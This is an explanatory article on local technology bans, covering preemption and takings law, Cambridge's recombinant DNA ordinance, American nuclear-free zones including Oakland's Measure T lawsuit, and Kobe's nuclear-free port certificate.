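# Local Technology Bans: Nuclear-Free Zones, GMO-Free Counties and Data Center Moratoria

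## Local bans and who can overrule them

A local technology ban is a rule that forbids a technology within a town, city, county or region. Since the 1970s, local governments have passed such rules against nuclear weapons and reactors, genetically modified crops, fracking (pumping fluid underground at high pressure to release oil and gas) and, most recently, data centers, the warehouses of computers that run internet services and artificial intelligence. By 1990, more than 160 American cities and counties had declared themselves nuclear-free zones, according to *The Constitutionality of Oakland's Nuclear Free Zone Ordinance*, a law review note from that year. *Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026) counted at least 222 local pauses on data centers, solar and wind farms and battery storage across 30 states by April 2026, more than half of them less than a year old.

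A state or national government can overrule many of the decisions a town or county makes, and the rules for when it may do so explain much of why some bans last and others don't.

### Where a town gets the power to forbid

American states have a general authority, called the police power, to protect public health, safety and welfare. The federal government has no equivalent. States delegate part of this power to local governments, mostly by statute, and its most familiar local use is zoning. A local government divides its land into districts and lists what owners may do in each. In 1926, the Supreme Court upheld zoning in *Village of Euclid v. Ambler Realty* and said judges should leave a zoning rule in place if reasonable people could disagree about whether it serves the public welfare.

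A landowner who argues only that a ban is foolish will nearly always lose. The arguments with a real chance are that the town had no power to pass it, that a higher law overrides it, or that the government owes the owner compensation.

A town's power to pass a ban depends on its state. Under Dillon's Rule, named for the Iowa judge who set it out in 1868, a local government has only the powers its state has expressly granted, plus whatever those grants necessarily imply or the locality's declared purposes require. Courts resolve reasonable doubts against the town. Home rule reverses the presumption, so a local government may act unless the state forbids it. In *Is Home Rule the Answer?*, Richardson, Gough and Puentes (2003) found that 39 states used Dillon's Rule, 31 for all municipalities and eight for only some, while ten did not. They also warned against treating the two doctrines as opposites,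 since every state gives its localities some discretion and none gives them complete autonomy. Nolon (2020) traces how constitutional amendments, statutes and court decisions have weakened Dillon's Rule over time.

Whether a local board can stop approving data centers for a year, and on what authority, depends on the state and sometimes on the type of local government, even if the项目 and the complaints about it are identical. A Michigan city's vote rests on home rule powers in the state constitution, while a neighboring township's rests only on a state zoning statute, with that statute's procedures and time limits. In North Carolina and Minnesota, a statute expressly allows such pauses, and an opponent has to show that the board skipped a required step. In Virginia, a county's vote would be void because the state's highest court has held that counties have no power to freeze applications.

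Home rule seldom protects a town from its state legislature, which can usually pass a statute withdrawing powers it has allowed the town. Britain and New Zealand have no states, and their local councils hold whatever powers Parliament gives them.

### How a higher law displaces a local one

Preemption is the displacement of a lower government's rule by a higher government's law. Adkins, Pepper and Sykes (2023), in *Federal Preemption*, a primer for the US Congress, sort it into three kinds:

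- Express preemption happens when the higher law contains words that displace the lower one. Federal pesticide law, for example, forbids states to add their own labeling requirements.
- Field preemption happens when Congress regulates a subject so thoroughly, or the federal interest in it is so dominant, that no room remains for anyone else. Nuclear safety is the standard example.
- Conflict preemption happens when nobody could obey both laws, or when the local rule obstructs what Congress was trying to do. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000) the Supreme Court rejected a claim that a carmaker should have installed airbags, because federal regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose among safety devices.

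A town's ban can fall outside a federal law's express preemption clause and still be preempted because it conflicts with federal law. In *Geier*, the statute's express preemption clause did not cover the state tort claim, but the Supreme Court held that the claim was preempted because it conflicted with a federal safety standard.

In *Wisconsin Public Intervenor v. Mortier* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court applied all three tests to an ordinance from Casey, Wisconsin, a town of 400 to 500 residents. In 1985 the town began to require permits for spraying pesticide from the air and for using it on land open to the public. Ralph Mortier applied to spray part of his land from the air. The town refused and limited where he could spray from the ground. He sued, and Wisconsin's highest court held by 4 to 3 that federal pesticide law had displaced the ordinance.

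The U.S. Supreme Court reversed. It found that the federal statute did not expressly bar local rules. The statute let "a State" regulate pesticide use without mentioning towns, but that omission did not exclude them, because towns are parts of states. The Court also found that Congress had not taken over the whole subject. If it had, it would have had little reason to forbid state labeling rules, and it had set up no permit system for pesticide use. Finally, the Court found no conflict between the federal and local laws, since Mortier could comply with both.

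This reasoning rests on a presumption that Congress does not displace the states' historic police powers unless that was its "clear and manifest purpose". The presumption also protects towns, because the Court judges local ordinances as it judges state laws. It can protect a local rule even when the rule restricts work for the federal government. In 1985 the highest court in Massachusetts let the city of Cambridge forbid a consulting firm to store and handle toxic chemicals that the firm was studying for the Department of Defense. But towns cannot rely on the presumption. Adkins and colleagues list a series of Supreme Court decisions that found preemption without mentioning it.

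Casey's victory was also conditional. The Court held that Congress had left each state to decide how much authority its localities should have over pesticides, so Wisconsin's legislature could have taken the power away. States, like Congress, can displace local rules expressly or by implication, and they are often the more immediate threat. In 2025, West Virginia expressly barred its counties and cities from enforcing local laws on data centers.

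### What a local government can do besides ban

Forbidding an activity on private land is the most drastic tool and the one most exposed to these challenges. A local government can also pause permits, refuse to buy from a firm or invest in it, set terms for the use of property it owns, such as a port, or decline to cooperate with efforts such as a national civil defense exercise. Oakland, California, combined several of these measures in a nuclear-free ordinance that voters approved in 1988. The ordinance prohibited nuclear weapons production and reactors, regulated the transport of radioactive material, and kept city contracts and investments away from companies doing nuclear weapons work.

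Courts generally give a town more freedom when it buys, invests or rents out a dock, acting more like an ordinary customer or owner, than when it regulates other people through a ban or pause. That freedom has limits. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that steered state purchasing away from companies doing business in Burma, because it interfered with federal sanctions. Declining to cooperate is probably a town's safest course against the federal government, since the Court held in *Printz v. United States* (1997) that Congress cannot order local officials to carry out a federal program. A state, however, can give orders to its own towns.

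The legally safer tools also do less. For example, a city can refuse to buy from a company, but that does not stop the company from building there.

### Bans, pauses and compensation

A moratorium temporarily halts approvals while a government studies a problem and writes permanent rules for it. Bommarito considers it essential that the halt be temporary, belong to an active planning process, and respond to an identified concern. A ban has no end date and does not require a study.

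Cambridge, Massachusetts, used a moratorium, regulations and a partial ban to control recombinant DNA research, which joins genetic material from different organisms. In 1976 Harvard planned a laboratory for this research, and on July 7 the city council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium. It covered only the experiments that federal guidelines ranked as more dangerous, and *Current Opinion* (1976), by the activist scientists of Science for the People, complained about that limit. The city manager then appointed a review board of residents, explaining in a letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976) that researchers in the field were divided and most already had settled views. The board concluded that the work could go ahead under rules stricter than the federal ones. Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* reported that in February 1977 the mayor's proposal for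 a total ban failed and the council unanimously adopted the board's rules. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) set fines of $200 a day, created a standing biohazards committee, and permanently banned the most hazardous class of experiment.

The difference between a pause and a ban matters most when an owner seeks compensation. The Fifth Amendment requires compensation when government takes private property, and a regulation that goes too far can count as a taking even if the government seizes nothing. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Supreme Court held that a rule that permanently eliminates all economically beneficial use of land is a taking. Few bans on a single technology come close to that, because the owner can usually still farm the land or build a warehouse on it. Courts decide most other claims under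 the balancing test of *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), and owners usually lose. The test weighs the owner's economic loss, the owner's expectations when investing, and the character of the government's action.

Moratoria looked riskier for governments after *First English Evangelical Lutheran Church v. County of Los Angeles* (1987), where the Court held that governments must pay for temporary takings too. If a one-year halt counted as a total loss of that year's value, governments would owe compensation for every planning pause. The Court rejected that reasoning in *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), a 6–3 decision on two moratoria that together stopped building around Lake Tahoe for about 32 months. It held that judges must consider the property's value over its whole life. At a discount rate of 5 percent, a one-year delay costs an owner about 5 percent of the land's development value, and a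 32-month delay costs about 12 percent, a real loss but far from a total one. The majority added that a moratorium of more than a year deserves "special skepticism".

Towns more often get into legal trouble through carelessness. Courts have struck down moratoria that councils adopted by simple motion when state law required an ordinance, and they view it unfavorably when a council promises a study and never starts it. Of the 348 moratorium texts Bommarito analyzed, 59 percent did not define what they were pausing.

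### Four questions to ask of any ban

A local ban can be judged by whether it survived in law, whether it changed what people built, grew or did, how higher governments responded, and whether national policy changed. A ban can do well on one of these and badly on the rest, and all four are harder to measure than they sound.

Legal durability can be measured by years in force, together with any lawsuits and their outcomes and any attempt by a legislature to override the rule. A rule's apparent years in force may include gaps. In *Asilomar Goes Underground*, a history of biotechnology regulation around Boston, Scheffler (2025) found that Cambridge accidentally repealed its ordinance in 1978. The mistake came to light only in 1980, when the biotechnology company Biogen wrote to ask about opening a laboratory. The ordinance can still look as if it ran unbroken for decades, because it appears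 with amendments from 1993 in the City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Ordinance* (2022).

Measuring a ban's effect on deployment, meaning the actual building, growing or use of a technology, requires a guess about what would have happened without the ban. Researchers can compare permit applications before and after it, and compare the area with similar places that passed no ban. They can also track projects that went elsewhere, because a ban that only moves a project to the next county doesn't change total deployment. A Cambridge councillor predicted in 1977 that scientists kept out of their laboratories would work "in their basements in Belmont", a nearby town. Instead, Harvard biologists borrowed bench space at MIT and at Cold Spring Harbor in New York, and one Harvard chemist, expecting delays at home, ran important experiments in Britain.

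A few years later, companies began moving to Cambridge instead. The Genetics Institute, a start-up, tried Somerville, which had no DNA ordinance, and gave up when residents objected. It opened in Boston, met opposition there too, and moved to Cambridge in 1982. Biogen, whose managers preferred strict rules to "uncertainty in surrounding communities", had already settled there. Cambridge Day (2026) reports that 130 biotechnology companies now hold city permits. The ordinance doesn't fully explain that number, since Biogen's scientific advisers also insisted on being near Harvard and MIT. But the case shows that a local restriction can go from deterring companies to attracting them once the rules are settled.

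Higher governments' responses, which include override bills, lawsuits and threats to funding, are easier to document. After the Cambridge vote, a House bill would have replaced local standards for DNA research with uniform national ones, and Harvard lobbied hard for it, according to Chira's *Red Tape and DNA*. Congress never enacted such a law.

A local ban's influence on national policy is its hardest effect to establish. The best evidence is a dated change that national officials trace to local action, and the weakest is a national change that merely came later. Copying by other towns and states is a separate kind of influence. Eight other cities and two states followed Cambridge in passing DNA laws, and Scheffler puts the number of communities with such rules around Boston at ninety by 2024. But the federal guidelines already existed when the Cambridge council voted, and within about two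 years the agency responsible for them was proposing to loosen them.

A ban that nobody challenges in court looks durable whatever its legal merits. Companies may find it cheaper to build elsewhere than to sue. Companies or universities may also comply voluntarily, as Harvard and MIT did in 1976, when they were "not legally bound to comply", according to Time. Strike, in *Council Extends DNA Experiment Ban; Wald, Meselson Debate Gene Research*, reported that the university scientists had agreed even to the extension. Or the ban may forbid something that nobody was doing. In 1986, Chicago passed an ordinance to phase out private nuclear weapons work in the city, but exempted the federal government. A survey of more than 300 Chicago firms with federal contracts then found none that did such work, so nobody had a reason to sue. The Justice Department did not sue over any American nuclear-free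 zone until September 1989, when it sued Oakland, whose ordinance affected the Navy's ability to supply its Pacific fleet.

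## American nuclear-free zones and the Oakland lawsuit

Communities in Japan began declaring themselves nuclear-free in the late 1950s, and American towns took up the idea in the 1980s, though most of their zones never interfered with weapons production. Nuclear Free America, a Baltimore group that kept the national count, listed 31 zones at the start of 1984 (Physics Today, *Cambridge nixes ban on nuclear-weapons activity*) and about 164 by September 1989 (Los Angeles Times, *Oakland Set for Showdown With Washington Over Nuclear-Free Zone*).

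### What the zones did

American nuclear-free zones included declarations of opposition, rules about how a city spent and invested its own money, and binding prohibitions on what others could do inside the city limits. Many places combined them.

Declarations were the most common type of nuclear-free zone, and only ten of the 31 zones in early 1984 had legal force. The actor Martin Sheen declared one in Malibu, California, as honorary mayor. Some towns made their declarations conditional on a Soviet sister city doing the same.

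Spending rules came a little later. In December 1983 the council of Takoma Park, Maryland, a Washington suburb of 18,000 people, barred the city from investing in any industry that produced nuclear weapons. It required contractors to certify that they did not help produce nuclear materials. The ordinance's backers told UPI (1983) that no other American zone had rules about a city's finances. By 1989 about 15 zones had rules against doing business with weapons companies. In Takoma Park this meant phasing out police cars made by General Motors, a large defense contractor.

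Binding bans were usually passed in places that had no nuclear weapons work to stop. In November 1983, the city council of Madison, Wisconsin, voted 14 to 7 to forbid the production of nuclear weapons through its zoning code, which affected no existing activity in the city. Chicago's 1986 ordinance gave private firms two years to stop weapons work, though its survey of more than 300 federal contractors found none. The city also refused to take part in civil defense programs for nuclear war and made August 6, the date of the Hiroshima bombing, an annual commemoration day (City of Chicago, 1986). In September 1989, Chicago was still gathering information about its defense contractors and had not tried to enforce the ordinance.

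### Votes where weapons work was at stake

In 1983 Mobilization for Survival, a peace group, put a measure on the November ballot in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that would have made it a crime to research, develop, test or produce nuclear weapons or their components in the city. Twenty-five other cities had approved similar measures by then, but Cambridge would have been the first to ban work already under way, The Harvard Crimson (1983) reported. Violators faced fines of up to $5,000 and 60 days in jail, and firms would have had two years to convert to other work. The campaign first targeted about 60 firms, then narrowed to one, the Charles Stark Draper Laboratory, an MIT spinoff that designed guidance systems for the MX and Trident missiles. Draper officials said that 85 percent of its work went toward nuclear weapons, according to The Harvard Crimson's *City Council Jeopardizes Nuke Free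 Referendum*. Draper said it would leave the city if the measure passed.

The measure lost by 17,331 votes to 11,667 (59.7 to 40.3 percent), according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Initiative to halt local nuclear-weapons development fails in Cambridge, Mass* (1983). A poll that Draper commissioned in June had found voters two to one in favor, so support fell by about 25 points in five months.

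People involved disagreed about why Cambridge voters rejected the measure. Draper's vice-president, Joseph O'Connor, gave much of the credit to the presidents of Harvard and MIT, whose opposition he thought made liberal voters feel less guilty about voting no. Supporters blamed their opponents' money. Draper had organized Citizens Against Research Bans, which raised $540,000, half of it from outside Massachusetts and much of that from weapons contractors such as General Dynamics and Rockwell. Supporters raised about $35,000, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Corporations Helped Halt Nuclear Free Cambridge* (1983).

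The two explanations overlap, since the money paid for the public relations consultants who rallied the professors. The opponents also had an argument that suited a university town. The Harvard historian Ernest May, who chaired their group, said the ban would cover teaching about arms control and ordinary software that ended up in a missile-carrying aircraft. Richard Schreuer, an organizer for the ban, replied that its text exempted basic research. Direct self-interest can explain little of the result, since only 180 of Draper's roughly 1,800 employees lived in Cambridge and the measure lost by more than 5,600 votes.

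In June 1990, voters in Alameda County, California, rejected a ban on nuclear weapons design by 145,674 to 71,047. The county is home to the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. The Center for Innovative Diplomacy's *Bulletin of Municipal Foreign Policy* (1990) reported that opponents spent more than $600,000, including $105,000 from General Electric, while supporters spent $55,000. Opponents attacked the cost of a new 15-member elected commission and warned that loose wording might deny radiation treatment to cancer patients, but said little about deterrence. The local medical society also urged a no vote.

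Measures also failed in places without a weapons laboratory. A month before the Alameda vote, voters in Eugene, Oregon, rejected a nuclear-free charter amendment by 70 percent to 30. On the same day as the Alameda vote, Marin County voters declined to close a loophole that let their county buy weapons makers' products through third parties. Nevada County, in northern California, approved the country's 170th nuclear-free zone that day with 53 percent of the vote.

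Berkeley's voters passed a ban in 1986 despite local weapons work. The City of Berkeley's *Nuclear Free Berkeley Act* (1986) listed the University of California's central administration, which ran the Livermore and Los Alamos laboratories, a research reactor on the Berkeley campus, and "numerous business firms" that produced weapons components under contract. Everyone on the list had two years to stop. Until they did, they had to put up signs reading "NUCLEAR WEAPONS WORK CONDUCTED HERE", and the city could cut off their services or encourage residents to obstruct them nonviolently. But the laboratories where physicists designed the bombs were outside the city limits, so the ordinance could reach only the university's offices and not the laboratories.

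### Measure T

Oakland, next door to Berkeley, had more at stake. Its neighbor Alameda was the home port for a third of the Navy's nuclear-powered surface warships. Oakland itself held a naval depot that stocked non-nuclear spare parts for nuclear weapons and an Energy Department office that oversaw design work at Livermore. On November 8, 1988, 57 percent of the city's voters approved Measure T, the Oakland Nuclear Free Zone Act. It contained four bans and one set of transport rules:

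- a ban on producing nuclear weapons, with a two-year grace period for existing weapons work;
- rules for moving nuclear weapons and hazardous radioactive materials through the city, including advance notice to residents;
- a ban on storing or reprocessing hazardous radioactive materials;
- a ban on city contracts with, and investments in, companies that knowingly worked on nuclear weapons;
- a ban on nuclear reactors.

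Oakland's measure defined "nuclear weapon" broadly, to include whatever guided, propelled or triggered the weapon and any component, radioactive or not, whose main function was to contribute to its operation. Chicago had exempted federal agencies, but Oakland's drafters decided not to. They defined the "person" who had to obey as including any "governmental agency", so the measure, read literally, applied to the Navy.

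Most of Oakland's politicians had not supported Measure T, but in May 1989 the city notified the federal government that it would try to enforce the law, which no nuclear-free zone had done before. The Justice Department sued on September 6, arguing that the ordinance could force some federal installations to leave (Los Angeles Times, *The State*, 1989).

Weapons companies had also been pressing the government to act against the zones. In March 1990 Nuclear Free America released leaked memoranda from the Aerospace Industries Association, a trade group of large weapons producers. According to the memoranda, the association's representatives had lobbied the deputy defense secretary and the energy secretary for regulations that would override the zones, and had proposed an executive order from President Bush that would take effect without public comment. The association welcomed the Oakland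 suit but did not think it would be enough to protect contractors. The memoranda are good evidence that the industry took the newer ordinances seriously. They are weaker evidence that its lobbying led to the lawsuit, because Oakland's own notice had given the government enough reason to sue.

### The judgment of August 1990

District Judge John Vukasin announced at a hearing in April 1990 that he would strike down nearly all of Measure T, and he issued his written opinion that August. He ruled without a trial, granting the government summary judgment because he thought it should win on the law whatever facts a trial might establish.

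The judge's broadest ground was the Constitution's war powers, which authorize Congress to raise armies, maintain a navy and provide for the common defense. He reasoned that defense policy belongs to the federal government, so a city may not pass laws that impede it, and that Measure T had both the purpose and the effect of doing so. He relied on *Tarble's Case* (1871), in which the Supreme Court called federal control over raising armies "plenary and exclusive". He also cited *Fossella v. Dinkins* (1985), in which New York courts struck down a proposed city charter amendment meant to keep military nuclear facilities out of New York City. *Fossella* was weak support because New York's highest court had upheld the result on state-law grounds without reaching the constitutional question.

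On this ground Vukasin struck down the weapons ban, the transport rules and the limits on city contracts and investments. He compared Oakland's position to that of the states that had tried to exempt themselves from national law before the Civil War. Yet he accepted that the actual interference would be small and would pose no insurmountable risk to national security. Oakland's defenders had relied on *De Canas v. Bica* (1976), where the Supreme Court let a state rule touching on immigration stand because its effect on federal policy was "speculative and indirect". Vukasin answered that Measure T was "so comprehensive, so complete, so all-encompassing" that it was bound to conflict with federal authority.

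The transport rules also failed under the Hazardous Materials Transportation Act of 1975, which lets the federal government regulate the shipping of dangerous goods. A city may add its own rules if they are consistent with the federal ones and do not unduly burden commerce, and courts had upheld New York City's routing rules for trucks carrying hazardous gases. But the Department of Transportation had ruled earlier in 1990 that Oakland's requirements were inconsistent with the federal rules, and the judge cited that ruling.

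The last ground was the Atomic Energy Act, which reserves radiation safety to the federal government and lets states and cities regulate nuclear activity only for other purposes. Vukasin held that the act displaced the parts of Measure T that dealt with military uses of atomic energy and with nuclear safety. Christina Nevins's *The Constitutionality of Oakland's Nuclear Free Zone Ordinance* faults him for citing two cases on this point without asking whether Oakland might have had permissible motives, such as protecting its economy. The criticism is correct, but on reactors, at least, asking that question probably would not have saved the city, because the measure's own findings objected to reactors for exposing people to radioactivity.

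The two provisions that the government had not challenged survived. One allowed the city to post nuclear-free signs at its boundary, and the other concerned its investments in US Treasury securities.

#### The appeal

The city council first decided to appeal but had changed its mind by September 1990. The measure's sponsors, Steven Bloom and the group Nuclear Free Oakland, tried to appeal in the city's place. In March 1992 the Ninth Circuit dismissed their case in *United States of America v. City of Oakland* (1992) without considering whether Measure T was constitutional.

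The sponsors lost their appeal because they challenged their exclusion from the case too late. Generally only a party to a lawsuit can appeal the result. The sponsors had asked to join at the start, and the government conceded on appeal that they had been entitled to. But Vukasin treated their request as denied and told them so at the April 1990 hearing. They could have appealed that refusal at once but waited for the final judgment. They also could have asked to join in order to appeal, but never did.

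The dispute produced only one federal judgment on whether an American nuclear-free zone was constitutional, a trial judge's opinion that other courts do not have to follow. The other zones stayed on the books. Chuck Johnson, the director of Nuclear Free America, saw no sign in 1990 that the government would go after them. He thought it wanted to use one successful suit to frighten other places out of passing laws like Oakland's.

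### Two restrictions that stood

Vukasin had to explain why Oakland lost when Cambridge had won *Arthur D. Little v. Commissioner of Health and Hospitals* (1985). In that case, a consulting firm that worked with chemicals for the Defense Department challenged a Cambridge regulation banning the testing, storage, transport and disposal of certain chemical warfare agents.

The Massachusetts judges, by contrast, thought a local rule isn't invalid merely because it has some incidental effect on a defense program. Anyone who wants to strike it down needs "hard evidence of conflict" with federal law, and the judges found none. The military could test the same chemicals in another city or on its own bases, and nothing in the record suggested that a densely populated city was specially suited to nerve gas research. The judges weighed this slight burden on defense against a serious risk to the neighbors.

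Vukasin called the Cambridge regulation a narrow public health rule and said Oakland's measure expressed "a general disapproval of nuclear weapons" and aimed to change federal policy. The text of the two laws supports that distinction. Nevins raises geography as another consideration for future cases. The Army did not need Cambridge, but the Navy already had ships and depots around Oakland and regularly moved nuclear material through the city. If courts take this difference into account, communities will have the least power to refuse a military activity where it is already concentrated, which is also where residents have the most reason to refuse it.

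The other restriction was a California law that barred new nuclear power plants until adequate storage for their waste was available. In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), the US Supreme Court upheld the moratorium. The Atomic Energy Act did not let states regulate radiation safety, but states had always judged the need for new power plants and their cost. California gave an economic reason for its law, that plants could become very expensive to build if utilities had nowhere to put the waste. The Court accepted that reason, although the law can easily be read as a safety measure.

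The purpose of a law therefore mattered as much as its effect. This test protects the states' ordinary control over electricity without letting them second-guess federal safety regulators. It also means that a court could uphold one moratorium and strike down an identical one because the first legislature cited economic reasons and the second cited safety.

In 1985 the Lawyers' Committee on Nuclear Policy advised towns to pass nuclear-free zone ordinances under the police power and to avoid presenting them as attempts to influence foreign policy. Measure T's findings followed that advice closely, with paragraphs on economic well-being and on city money that could go to human services.

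Michael Shuman, writing in the Center for Innovative Diplomacy's bulletin after the April ruling, thought the advice had been a mistake. Oakland's voters plainly wanted to end the arms race, he wrote, and nobody believed the lawyers who claimed otherwise. He also warned that a city could win in court by proving that its law didn't work. His example was a 1989 case in which Maryland's highest court upheld Baltimore's refusal to invest pension money in companies doing business in South Africa, because it found the effect on South Africa "minimal and indirect". Shuman wanted cities to argue openly that they have a right to take part in foreign policy.

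His remedy, openly admitting that Measure T aimed at national policy, was weaker than his diagnosis. Vukasin struck down the measure largely because he believed it had that aim, so admitting it would only have helped the government. The Supreme Court's later decision against Massachusetts's Burma purchasing law makes the open argument look even weaker.

On June 30, 1992, three months after the appeal failed, Oakland's council voted 9 to 0 for a more cautious replacement. Ordinance 11478 still has the nuclear-free name but drops most of the original's substance. It exempts the federal and state governments and the Port of Oakland.

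| Subject | Measure T (1988) | Ordinance 11478 (1992) |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons work | Ban covering government agencies as well as companies | Allowed on federal or state land; elsewhere only with a city permit |
| Transport | Notice to residents and city rules for shipments | Designated routes on city streets, with state and interstate highways exempt; the city can only ask federal agencies to comply |
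| Radioactive materials | Ban on storage and reprocessing | No storage ban |
| City contracts | None with weapons companies unless no reasonable alternative exists | 5 percent preference for other companies in sealed bidding; stricter rules, with cost exceptions, for work awarded without bids |
| Investments | None in weapons companies | None new; the city sells old ones within two years unless it would lose heavily |
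| Reactors | Ban | The city manager tells state and federal agencies that Oakland "strongly opposes" any proposal |

A company that does weapons work without a permit risks a $100 fine for a first offense. When deciding on permits, the city manager considers how close the work is to earthquake faults and homes and how easily firefighters can reach it. The Massachusetts judges had respected local concerns of this kind.

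### Nuclear-free purchasing since then

The purchasing rules are the part of the movement that still affects what cities do. A production ban applies only within city limits, but a purchasing rule can affect a company no matter where it builds weapons.

In *Taming the New Breed of Nuclear Free Zone Ordinances*, Borchers and Dauer (1988) argued that no city could enforce a ban on contracts with nuclear weapons makers. State statutes required local governments to give contracts to the "lowest responsible bidder", and a company's missile work has no bearing on whether its bid for office supplies is the lowest. Borchers and Dauer also argued that refusing to buy from these companies amounted to regulating weapons production, which the Atomic Energy Act forbids local governments to do, and that it obstructed federal control of military and foreign affairs.

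Vukasin accepted a version of the last argument two years later when he struck down Oakland's contract rules. Johnson, of Nuclear Free America, had expected the appeals court to restore at least those rules, since a city ordinarily decides how to spend its own money. Because the appeal failed, no higher court decided the question. The bidding objection may be the most practical of the three, because a losing bidder has a direct interest in raising it. Oakland's 1992 ordinance reduces the problem but does not remove it. The 5 percent preference does not apply where a federal or state funder prohibits it, and the council can waive it on larger bids if it would add $10,000 or more to the price.

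Cities first had trouble finding suppliers they could buy from. Berkeley's rule bars contracts with companies that knowingly work on nuclear weapons unless the council finds that "no reasonable alternative exists". In the spring of 1988 the council waived the rule to buy six police radios from General Electric, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The State* (1988). Phil Kamlarz, the assistant city manager, said that practically every large electronics firm or carmaker was in the nuclear business somehow, and that checking on suppliers took "a lot more staff work than anyone ever imagined".

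The rule has occasionally changed a purchase. In 2004 Berkeley's public library bought an electronic checkout system from Checkpoint, which handed its servicing business to 3M in 2008. The library needed a waiver to sign a maintenance contract with 3M. On January 5, 2009, the city's Peace and Justice Commission voted 7 to 1 against the waiver (Warfield, 2009). The council overrode the commission three weeks later but limited the waiver to two years. In October 2010 the library signed with another vendor, Bibliotheca (Berkeley Daily Planet, 2010). Some residents who commented on the replacement objected to the technology itself and wanted barcodes.

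Oakland's rule had its one big test in early 2013, when the city was about to hire Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC) to build the Domain Awareness Center, which would pool surveillance feeds from the city and the port. SAIC did a good deal of nuclear weapons work. Since 2000 it had received at least $78 million from the National Nuclear Security Administration, the federal agency that oversees weapons laboratories, according to East Bay Express' *Oakland Surveillance Contractor Lied On Official Documents*.

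SAIC had assumed in its proposal that Oakland would grant a waiver. City staff told the company that only the council could do so, at a public hearing, and they feared the delay would cost the city $2.9 million in federal grant money. SAIC then signed the city's nuclear-free disclosure form, stating under penalty of perjury that it did no nuclear weapons work. Nobody at City Hall revisited the matter until July, when the journalist Ali Winston discussed the company's weapons contracts on the radio.

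The city's contracts office eventually made a formal finding that SAIC did nuclear weapons work, and the council reopened the contract for the project's second phase to other bidders. Opponents of the surveillance center, who had obtained the emails that exposed all this, valued the nuclear ordinance mainly as a way to fight the project. It helped them again in 2014, when all four members of the council's public safety committee questioned whether the replacement contractor might be ineligible for the same reason, Tavares reported. In March, after months of public objections about privacy, the council cut the project back sharply and removed the city's own surveillance systems from it, according to the ACLU of Northern California's *Unchecked Mass Surveillance of the Entire City of Oakland is Not OK* (2014). The nuclear rule slowed the project and helped its critics, but the privacy campaign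 better explains the final vote.

When the city administrator asked how often Oakland granted waivers, the contracts director replied by email that the city had never needed one before, even though the ordinance had passed 21 years earlier. Berkeley needed a waiver for police radios within two years of passing its own ordinance. Oakland's departments may have been remarkably careful, but more likely contractors had been signing the form and nobody had been checking.

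*Nuclear Weapon Divestment*, a guide for campaigners from Physicians for Social Responsibility, describes how cities screen contractors differently. Takoma Park staff vet every company that competes for a contract, Madison vets only those seeking large contracts, and Berkeley and Oakland rely on contractors' own signed statements. The guide recommends allowing waivers and concentrating on 24 large weapons producers, because most American cities depend on software and computers from companies such as Microsoft and Dell that also have Defense Department contracts.

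The rules remain in several city codes. The City of Berkeley's *Nuclear free contracts and investments* (1986), its purchasing section, has no recorded amendments since voters approved it. The City of Takoma Park's *Nuclear-Free Zone* chapter, which the council revised in 2021, still limits contracts and investments. According to NuclearBan.US, the city council of Spokane, Washington, approved a new ordinance in November 2022 that prohibits work on nuclear weapons in the city and bars the city from doing business with the industry, after a three-year campaign by Veterans for Peace and other local groups.

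## Nuclear-free local governments in Japan, New Zealand and Britain

Councils in Japan, New Zealand and Britain also opposed nuclear weapons, but few of them tried a direct ban like the one that led Oakland to lose its lawsuit. The port city of Kobe asked foreign warships to certify that they carried no nuclear weapons, which kept American warships out for half a century. British councils refused to help their government rehearse for nuclear war, and their refusals stopped a national exercise. New Zealand's councils made declarations that they had no means to enforce. Only in New Zealand did national policy change in the direction the councils wanted, and the councils were one of several causes.

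### Kobe's certificate

In 1967 Japan's government announced that the country would not possess nuclear weapons, produce them or let them in. People in Kobe, a large port near Osaka, had reason to question the last promise. Japan Press Weekly, which has links to the Japanese Communist Party, reports in *US applies for its warship to be permitted to call at Kobe* (2025) that 432 US warships called there between 1960 and 1974. On March 18, 1975, the city council voted unanimously to bar ships carrying nuclear weapons from the port.

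The city could act on that vote because Japanese law puts local governments in charge of most ports. Kobe began requiring every foreign naval vessel to submit a document certifying that it carried no nuclear weapons. Under this rule, known as the Kobe formula, the city did not have to search ships or prove anything about them, and it did not bar American ships as such. But the US Navy would not supply the certificate, because it would neither confirm nor deny that any particular ship had nuclear weapons aboard. For 50 years no US warship entered the port, and the United States did not apply to send one.

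This made the formula hard to challenge in court. Japan's government would have had serious arguments, since it conducts foreign affairs and its agreement with Washington on US forces gives American military ships access to Japanese ports. But the United States never applied, so Kobe never had to issue a refusal that anyone could challenge.

The formula's effect on nuclear weapons is harder to establish than its effect on ships. American warships could still use the naval bases at Yokosuka and Sasebo and visit other civilian ports. South China Morning Post's *Did Tokyo secretly allow US warships carrying nuclear weapons dock Japan's ports* reports that Takashi Shinobu, a professor at Nihon University, concluded after 20 years of research that successive Japanese governments had turned a blind eye to American nuclear weapons in the region. If he is right, the weapons could still enter Japan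 through ports other than Kobe. The United States took nuclear weapons off its surface ships in the early 1990s, so for roughly the last 30 of its 50 years, the certificate kept out American ships that almost certainly carried none.

Few other Japanese ports tried to copy Kobe, and the best-known attempt failed. In 1999 the governor of Kochi Prefecture proposed adding a certificate requirement to its port ordinance. The Foreign Ministry objected that a port manager could not interfere with the national government's diplomacy, and the prefectural assembly never passed the measure. Kobe had established its practice by council resolution, before the national government had settled on a response. US warships continued to visit other ports. In 2025 the minesweeper USS Warrior called at Niigata, which had last received a US warship in 2018, The Japan Times reported.

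The same ship, USS *Warrior*, ended Kobe's record on March 24, 2025, when it docked at the city's Maya Wharf without a certificate that it carried no nuclear weapons. About 120 people, including peace activists, had gathered at the wharf (Japan Press Weekly's *USS ‘Warrior’ arrives at Kobe wharf in disregard of ‘Kobe Formula’* (2025)). U.S. Navy's *Warrior Completes Port Visit to Kobe, Japan* (2025) describes a two-day visit that strengthened the alliance and introduced nearly 90 sailors to the city.

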